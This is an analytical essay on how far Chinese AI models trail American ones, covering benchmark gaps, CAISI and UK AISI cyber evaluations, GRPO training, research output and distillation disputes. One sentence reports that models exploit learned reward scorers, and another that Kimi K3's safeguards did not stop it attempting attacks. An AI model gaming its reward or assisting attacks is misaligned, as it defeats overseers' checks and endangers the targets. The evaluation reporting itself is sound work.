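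Chinese spending seems to be concentrating in a few companies. In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan, Tencent's was 52.8 billion and Baidu's was 11.4 billion, according to Caixin Global. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), argues that only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are still investing in every stage of AI, from data centres to applications. It also argues that China cannot overtake the United States cheaply, and notes that DeepSeek's first step after raising money was to start building a large data centre.

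## How far have Chinese open-weight reasoning models closed the gap?

Published estimates of China's lag can differ fourfold for a single model. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, its own benchmark results put the model about two months behind the American leaders, but CAISI tested it on a different set of benchmarks and put the lag at about eight months. Other sources give the gap in Arena points, as a percentage or as a share of tasks solved, and their results range from near equality to a wide American lead.

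### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The longest Chinese lag Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025 was 14 months. It probably dates from the period after GPT-4, when the frontier moved slowly. GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scored only 130, so a Chinese model four points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 was more than a year behind.

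DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap when it was released in January 2025. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, it trailed the top American model by only 5 Arena points the following month, and on the ECI it was about three points behind OpenAI's best model. CAISI later found that R1 solved 25% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Anthropic's Opus 4, released four months after R1, solved 67%, but the two models were less than three percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

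The gaps stayed widest in practical work through 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. In November, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI rated the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

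Chinese releases came quickly in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April, when Z.ai also released GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek released V4 Pro. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the world's top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai.)

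Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Cross (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* that this was within three points of Anthropic's Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost.

The gap was far larger in hacking ability. A week after K3's release, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

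Two more Chinese models arrived late in the year. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports the company's claim that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked among the strongest open-weight models by December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot took 93 days to match an American closed model on the Progress Index. But K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index.

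| Date | Chinese model | Measure | Gap to American leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Arena score | 5 points |
| March 2026 | Best Chinese model | Arena score | 39 points |
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese model at each date | ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | about 2 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
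| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 3 points |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32% against 76% |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index | 11 to 12 points |

### What a lead of 2.7% means

Stanford HAI also expressed the 39-point Arena gap of March 2026 as a lead of 2.7%, which sounds negligible. The percentage has no real meaning, because it divides the 39 points by a rating of about 1,450, and the zero point of that rating is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every model's rating, its predicted votes would stay the same, but the lead would become 8.7%.

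On the Elo scale, the chance that a model rated d points above another wins a vote, leaving out ties, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For d = 39, this is 0.556, so the top American model would win about 56% of votes against the best Chinese model. R1's 5-point deficit in February 2025 meant losing 50.7% of votes, which is practically a tie. By this measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew over those 13 months but stayed small enough that many users would not notice it.

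February 2025 was also a favorable starting date for the Chinese models, because R1 had just come out and a follower is usually closest to the leader right after releasing a model.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put China's AI gap with the US at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews. The article also mentions that two Chinese models placed in the global ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions. If the 6% comes from scores like LiveBench's, it is more meaningful than Arena's 2.7%, because a score of zero on such a benchmark means the model answered nothing correctly.

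Even then, percentage gaps can understate differences near the top of a scale. If the leader answers 80% of questions correctly and the follower 75.2%, the follower is 6% behind but makes 24% more mistakes. With scores of 50% and 47%, the follower is also 6% behind but makes only 6% more mistakes. As models approach a benchmark's maximum score, percentage gaps tend to shrink whether or not the follower's time lag is shrinking.

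In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, again the lowest on record. This may be a later figure from the Bloomberg series. Neither percentage shows how many months separate the two countries, because that also depends on how fast American scores were rising.

### Chat votes and difficult tasks

Arena shows a much smaller gap than CAISI does, partly because voters mostly compare answers to requests that both models can handle. When both answers are good, people choose by tone, length or taste, and each model wins about half the votes. Suppose the American model wins every vote on the requests that only it can handle, and half of the rest. If only 12% of requests were that hard, it would win 56% of votes overall (0.12 + 0.88/2), which is about the win rate implied by a 39-point lead. A lead of that size can therefore exist alongside a large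 difference on the hardest work.

CAISI's scale works almost the same way as Arena's, but it is based on the odds of solving a task rather than of winning a vote. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. V4 Pro would solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving, and about 7% of those that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

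Kimi K3 similarly came close to Fable 5 on a general index but trailed the leading American models on the UK AISI and CAISI tests, which required long chains of correct steps where one failure can stop all progress. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of theirs.

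K3 stopped short of arbitrary code execution on all 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. Arbitrary code execution is the worst outcome for a victim and lets an attacker run any program on the machine.

These results cover only cybersecurity, though, and don't give a lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI call them preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so K3's overall cyber score relies on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary user might therefore find a much smaller gap, or even get more help from K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

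### Why DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about V4 Pro

DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with American models on benchmarks it chose and found it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well.

Most of the disagreement comes from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks. In PortBench, a model must rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles, and CTF-Archive-Diamond contains difficult hacking challenges. The other six cover science, competition mathematics and the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-Bench Verified.

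| Average score | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and SWE-Bench Verified (six benchmarks) | 92% | 87% | 88% |
| PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 76% | 56% | 41% |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the first six, as DeepSeek's figures suggest, but is about 16 percentage points behind on the other three.

One possible reason is contamination, where a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or close copies of them. PortBench has never been public, and only a few outside companies may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. V4 Pro scored well below Opus 4.6 on both, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained on material resembling the public tests. The two software benchmarks are especially suggestive, because V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench.

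But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern. It scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, compared with V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. The two models also tied on the hacking challenges, at 32%. CAISI built that benchmark from challenges on a public platform, so contamination should have helped V4 Pro there too.

Differences in test difficulty explain the results at least as well as contamination does. The three leading models in CAISI's comparison all scored 92% or more on each of the three mathematics contests, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. PortBench and the hacking challenges are much harder, so weaker models fall further behind on them. Contamination may have raised some of V4 Pro's scores, but CAISI's results can be explained without it.

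### Objections to CAISI's method

One fair objection to CAISI's weighting is that V4 Pro's three worst benchmarks determine half of its result. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight and divides that weight equally among the benchmarks in the domain. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so the hacking challenges and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles each count for 20%, while each mathematics contest counts for less than 7%. PortBench, the third of the worst benchmarks, counts for 10%. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would reduce the share of these three to a third and would probably shorten the lag.

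CAISI's earlier results support this objection. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes GPT-5's scores on four benchmarks that CAISI reused to evaluate V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, tested in 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 96% |

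V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 on all four benchmarks. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two rounds, which could matter for SWE-Bench in particular. If it did not, V4 Pro must have done worse on the remaining benchmarks, because the two models came out level overall. A developer who mainly needs science and mathematics could reasonably conclude that the lag was shorter than eight months.

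There are still good reasons to weight the hard benchmarks heavily. Tests on which all strong models score near the top do little to show which one is ahead, and hacking and software engineering are closer to the work people now pay the most for. CAISI's choice is defensible, but its reported margin of error (28 points either way for V4 Pro) doesn't account for how much the result depends on that choice.

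Another objection is that CAISI ran the software and hacking tests with a fixed text limit and the general-purpose agent program built into Inspect, a framework for testing models. A developer's own tools might get more out of its model, and a cheap model that writes a lot could hit the limit before it finishes. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to get lower SWE-Bench scores than other testers. It applied the same limits to every model, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it was running V4 Pro. That check makes a faulty installation unlikely, but GPQA is a question-and-answer test, so it can't show whether the agent program suited V4 Pro.

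The statistical model also gives each AI system a single level of ability, as if an advantage in mathematics carried over to hacking. That works badly for a model with abilities as uneven as V4 Pro's. CAISI says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Two of the inputs are less reliable than the others, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the benchmark's official method.

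Finally, CAISI answers to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's results have been less one-sided. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. A British institute also co-wrote the Kimi K3 assessment, which found one of the widest gaps. Political bias could still influence which domains CAISI tests, but there is little sign of it in the scores.

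### Four months for open-weight models, seven for China

Epoch AI, which belongs to neither government, reports two averages that seem to conflict. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, but open-weight models have trailed by an average of only four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 ECI points.

The seven-month average is the gap between the best Chinese model, open or closed, and the American frontier, while the four-month average is the gap between the best open-weight model from any country and the best closed one. This distinction made little difference in early 2026 because the leading open-weight models were Chinese. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.6 also scored more than a point higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which was released the same day.

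If the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed one is American, China's lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag. So by Epoch AI's method, China's lag was at most about four months in this period, well below the earlier average. But Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November, and if other Chinese companies do the same, the open-weight lag could grow while China's does not.

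Whether the lag fell by almost half depends on how one measures it. The next table shows the simplest measure, the number of months between the release of the first American model with at least the same ECI score and the release of each Chinese model. The last column compares each Chinese model with the leading American model on the day the Chinese model came out. All scores come from one version of the index, which covers models up to May 2026.

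| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag | Gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months | 1.6 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 months | 4.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months | 7.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months | 6.0 points |
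| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 months | 7.8 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months | 6.1 points |

Only the first of these lags is as short as four months. The lags show no clear trend, but the gap in points was much larger in 2026 than in July 2025.

Measuring the lag only on release days understates it, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when Moonshot released it, but more than eight months behind when K2.6 replaced it. Averaging over every day from January to 19 May 2026 gives a gap of about 8 points, the same as Epoch AI's figure, but a lag of about seven months. The same calculation for late July to December 2025 gives a lag of about six months.

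Epoch AI's comparison also suggests a longer lag than four months. It describes the 8-point gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI may have used a looser rule for when one model has caught up with another, or its average may include releases after May.

A looser rule would be reasonable because the scores are uncertain. K2.6's 90% interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the lower end, it would have been over eight months behind. At the upper end, it would have been the top-scoring model in the world for three days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap is less uncertain than this range suggests, because some of the error affects all recent models in the same way, but estimates of it could still easily differ by two or three months.

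CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is therefore at the high end of the ECI range for spring 2026. DeepSeek's estimate of two months is shorter than any lag in the table.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these comparisons depend on models that companies have released or let others test. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The Qwen3 model of July 2025 was therefore seven months behind o3 counting from the announcement, or three counting from the release. Epoch AI lists both dates for o3, and its reported minimum gap of four months suggests that it does not simply count from release.

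Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true lag is longer than the lag between public releases only if American companies take longer than Chinese companies do to release a finished model. American companies sometimes wait several months, as OpenAI did with o3. Apart from announcements like o3's, outsiders have little evidence of how long either side usually waits.

### The estimate of nine months

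Reports in late November 2026 described a longer lag. Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The figure appears to come from DeepSeek researchers, whose internal discussions The Information reported in *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, those researchers estimated in October that the gap could widen to nine months if American companies completely stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models. They put the current gap at about three to six months. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast, so it can't confirm CAISI's measurement of eight months.

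The estimate of three to six months deserves some weight. DeepSeek's researchers know their own unreleased models, and they had less reason to exaggerate how good those models are in a private discussion than in a technical report. They could still be too optimistic about their own work, and they presumably know no more than other outsiders about American companies' unreleased models.

The forecast also shows how much China's lag depends on what the United States does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that anyone considering a slowdown in American development should ask how large the gap would then be. Some Chinese capability comes from American models and chips, so a lag measured while both countries are developing AI at full speed doesn't show how quickly China would advance if the United States slowed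 down.

### Did the lag shrink?

The lag in months fell between the period after GPT-4 and the release of R1, assuming the 14-month maximum dates from that period. Since early 2025 it has mostly stayed around half a year, shorter after a strong Chinese release and longer just before the next one. The ECI shows no further decline up to May 2026.

Evidence for the second half of 2026 is thinner and more favourable to China. DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model released 93 days earlier. But 93 days understates the lag if another American model reached K3.1 Pro's level first. GLM-5.1, for example, passed GPT-5.4 mini on the ECI three weeks after OpenAI released it, but GPT-5 had reached the same level eight months earlier.

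The gap in scores has grown since R1. On Arena, it grew from 5 points to 39. On the ECI, it grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to an average of 8 in early 2026. On the Intelligence Index, Moonshot's best model was 3 points behind in July 2026 and 11 to 12 behind in December, though a change in the index could account for some of that increase.

The gap in scores can grow while the lag in months stays the same, because the gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the frontier's monthly gain. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American frontier rose by about 0.3 ECI points a month, so a six-month lag would have meant a gap of less than two points. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, it rose by about 1.1 points a month, so the same lag would have meant a gap of between six and seven points.

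## Does China's catching up show that its research lead mattered?

Chinese models were probably more than a year behind American ones for part of 2024, and since DeepSeek-R1 they have mostly been about half a year behind. China had led the world in AI papers for years by then, but its developers also gained chips, money and access to American models' answers while they were catching up. Any of these could have narrowed the gap without much help from the country's research.

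### The argument from research strength

Digital Science, a company that sells research data, argued in July 2025 that China's research lead had helped it catch up in AI. Its chief executive, Daniel Hook, studied AI research from 2000 to 2024 using the company's database, Dimensions. He counted about 60,000 publications for 2024, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's total, so he presumably defines AI much more narrowly.

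*New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), the company's summary, says that China published as much in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and attracted more than 40% of the world's citation attention. China had 30,000 active AI researchers, and 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers that year. Hook sees DeepSeek as a sign of what this research base can do, arguing that it shows China's "technological independence" and its ability to innovate around American chip restrictions.

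The argument is plausible, but the summary puts DeepSeek next to the publication figures without showing which research the company used or where its staff trained. "Independence" is also a strong word for a model that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. Hook also finds that the EU "struggles to convert research into applied outputs", so even by his own account good research is not enough.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) argued that people could have predicted DeepSeek's success. Since early 2023 it has tracked the most-cited 10% of papers in 64 technologies. ASPI's *Could've seen it coming*, written just after R1 caused a fall in American technology shares, reports that China passed the United States in machine learning in 2017. From 2019 to 2023 China had 36.5% of the highly cited papers, against 15.4% for the United States. In natural language processing, the field closest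 to language models, the United States was just ahead, with 24.8% to China's 24.1%.

Unlike most explanations of DeepSeek, the tracker predates R1 by two years. But it puts China ahead in 57 of the 64 technologies, so it would have seemed to predict almost any Chinese success. Its two AI figures also point to different outcomes. The machine learning figure suggested that China would be well ahead in models by 2025, while the near tie in language processing was closer to what happened.

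### Where Chinese labs found their researchers

The origins of Chinese AI companies and their founders provide more direct evidence. Z.ai began in 2019 as a spin-off from a laboratory at Tsinghua University. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, studied at Tsinghua before taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States. ModelBest, which builds small models that can run on phones, also grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. ASPI ranks Tsinghua second in the world for highly cited machine-learning research. But Tsinghua also admits many of China's strongest students, some of whom might have founded good companies whatever their professors published.

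DeepSeek is a harder case because it came out of a hedge fund. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of everyone credited on the company's first five papers, using OpenAlex, which records the institutions that researchers list on their publications. Zegart and Johnston added two more papers in an update that the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI published in June 2026.

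| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Entire recorded career at Chinese institutions | 55% | 54% |
| Any American affiliation | 24% | about 30% |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 98% of the authors with known affiliations had worked or studied at a Chinese institution. Of these, 53 had been at the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes, 21 at Peking University and 16 at Tsinghua. Of the 49 with an American affiliation, 31 had it for only one year.

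DeepSeek's researchers had publication records about as strong as those of OpenAI's staff. The 265 people credited on the system card for OpenAI's o1 had a median of 338 citations, somewhat more than DeepSeek's 249, but their median h-index, which rewards having many well-cited papers, was slightly lower. The jump in DeepSeek's median to 681 citations in the update is less informative, because DeepSeek's own papers had by then collected many citations.

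OpenAlex seems to have mixed up some of these authors with other people of the same name. The American affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. The first study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his hedge fund there. Mistakes like these add foreign affiliations to Chinese careers, so the true share of wholly Chinese careers may be higher than 55%. They could also explain why the authors with American affiliations look so accomplished, since a few senior namesakes would raise the group's average.

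Other errors have the opposite effect and hide foreign training. Someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would appear never to have left China. ASPI notes that some of DeepSeek's team had worked at foreign companies' operations inside China, such as Microsoft Research Asia, so a career spent entirely in China can include several years of training by an American company. The author lists also include data annotators and business staff, who made up about a quarter of those credited on DeepSeek-V3.

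Even with these problems, it seems safe to conclude that China's universities and institutes trained most of DeepSeek's researchers. This is the best evidence that Chinese research contributed to Chinese models.

### From a mathematics paper to DeepSeek-R1

It is also possible to follow a single published idea into a model. In February 2024, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) while training a small model to solve mathematics problems. DeepSeek used it a year later for the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1. The company's paper on that model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the method worked for R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone:

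1. The model writes 16 different answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a score, r. In the simplest case, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. This is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much the model gains from any one change, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

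Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If 12 are correct, the advantages are 0.6 and −1.7. A correct answer to a hard question therefore has a larger effect than one to an easy question. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later study that used a variant of GRPO, leaves such groups out.

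GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the final score from a partly written answer. This prediction is difficult when the reasoning is long, because the first model may correct a mistake partway through. Training the second model also takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO uses less of both by replacing the second model with the average score of a group of answers to the same question.

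GRPO gave Shao and colleagues a modest gain, raising their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a benchmark of competition mathematics. R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a harder contest, over 10,400 training steps. The tests differ, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but GRPO alone clearly can't account for R1-Zero's. R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion parameters and could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the earlier model. DeepSeek also replaced the learned scoring model it used in 2024 with fixed rules, because models find ways to exploit a learned one.

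DeepSeek probably could have managed without GRPO. When the company compared the two methods on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning. So GRPO mainly saved computing power and effort, which was valuable to a company short of chips.

The same story can support the argument about people. Three of the four core contributors to the 2024 paper were interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities. Two of them, Zhihong Shao and Qihao Zhu, were later core contributors to R1, according to Zegart and Johnston. The work added one paper to China's count, but it also gave DeepSeek a method and some of the people who understood it best.

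### A published method is available to everyone

The 2024 paper was in English and free to read, so it could help an American company as much as a Chinese one. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes how SWE-RL, a project led by Meta researchers, used GRPO. The project's model solved 41% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a record for a model of its size, about a year after Shao and colleagues published the method. The idea went from OpenAI to DeepSeek and back to an American company in less than eight years. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more generally that the two countries draw on each other's research and open-source tools.

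Published ideas raise capability in every country that can use them, so they can't easily explain why one country gains on another. China's lead in papers would give its own developers an advantage only if they could use the ideas sooner or better than others. DeepSeek presumably had GRPO for some months before publishing it. But the method had been public for eleven months when DeepSeek released R1, and nobody else had used it to release a comparable open-weight model.

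Europe and India also count against a simple link, since both publish heavily and neither has had a comparable rise in models. So research is not sufficient, though it may still be necessary. European and Indian developers had far less money than the leading Chinese ones, so it's hard to know what their researchers could have built with more.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the research lead. China's models gained most of their ground in 2024 and early 2025, almost two decades after China first took the lead in AI papers. Several other things changed shortly before those gains. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and Liang's hedge fund could pay for chips and engineers without waiting for outside investors. Reasoning training then let developers improve their models a great deal with little extra compute.

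Some analysts think the chip shortage helped. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say export controls apparently "forced DeepSeek to seek optimisations", for instance in how it managed memory. GRPO fits that description, since it saves the memory a second model would use. On this view, engineers under pressure mattered more than the amount of research China produced. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, warns against treating DeepSeek as typical of China's innovation system, because the company had no strong ties to the government.

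China's research lead could have helped it catch up even if something else determined when it did. New, well-funded companies could hire hundreds of capable researchers in 2023 because universities had spent the previous decade training them. The timing argument is therefore a stronger objection to using paper counts to forecast AI capability than to the claim that capability depends on earlier research.

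### How much came from American models?

The most disputed cause is distillation. If most of China's progress came from copying American answers, its own research would deserve little credit.

The accusations grew more formal over the summer of 2026. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials accused the company of stealing intellectual property. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies of distilling American models in industrial-scale campaigns (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Three weeks later, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had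 used distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing had already made that accusation against American companies in July.

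The ministry's two answers are in some tension, because defending a practice as normal does little to show that it didn't happen. Open borrowing does happen in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open-weight models. But those models are free to use, while the American complaints concern models that their owners never released.

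DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model, V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such material on purpose. Outsiders can't check this, but R1-Zero's training at least suggests how much was possible without copying. DeepSeek reports that its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and the required format, used no worked solutions from any other model, and raised AIME accuracy by 62 percentage points.

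Later models may have relied more heavily on distillation. If DeepSeek's researchers are right that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine without it, distillation shortens their lag by three to six months. That is a large effect compared with the current lag, but a country nine months behind the frontier would still be ahead of almost everyone else.

Like published papers, distillation is available to developers in other countries, so it doesn't fully explain China's rise in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a French or Indian developer can get those models' answers more easily than a Chinese one can. Contracts and the risk of lawsuits probably deter some developers outside China from training on them. But a company also needs capable engineers, chips and a good base model before other models' answers can bring it close to the frontier.

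### Learning from other countries' research

Economists call the ability to understand and use other people's knowledge absorptive capacity. Suppose that W is the stock of methods available to everyone and q is the share that a country's developers can put to use. Their useful knowledge is then

K = qW.

W is the same for every country, but q differs. A country's own research can raise its q even if nobody uses the results, because the people who did the research can read other people's papers critically and tell which ideas are worth trying.

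DeepSeek's earlier research seems to have helped it respond quickly to o1-preview. Its researchers already had GRPO and nearly a year's experience of applying reinforcement learning to mathematics. A company without that background might have needed much longer.

Patents give a broader view of who learns from whom. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, used a language model to identify about 877,000 American AI patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 652,000 Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023. They then measured how readily inventors in each country cite the other's patents. For China the measure is

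p = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents).

Suppose inventors can choose from 1,000 American and 2,000 Chinese patents, and new Chinese patents cite each group 300 times. Then p = 0.30/0.15 = 2, so new Chinese patents are twice as likely to cite an American patent as a Chinese one. Dividing by the number of patents matters because China now grants so many. China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197, according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford brief on the study.

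Chinese and American patents have become more likely to cite each other since 2005. But Chinese AI patents draw on American work more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents draw on Chinese work less than other American patents do. SCCEI concludes that China leads in AI patents but still learns more from America than America learns from China.

This is a problem for Hook's claim of technological independence, but it fits absorptive capacity well. China's AI research grew enormously while its inventors came to rely more on American knowledge relative to their own. If domestic research had mainly replaced foreign ideas, one would expect that reliance to fall. The imbalance may also have more mundane causes, such as American inventors' difficulty in reading Chinese patents. The data end before R1 and cover areas such as computer vision and hardware that have little to do with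 language models.

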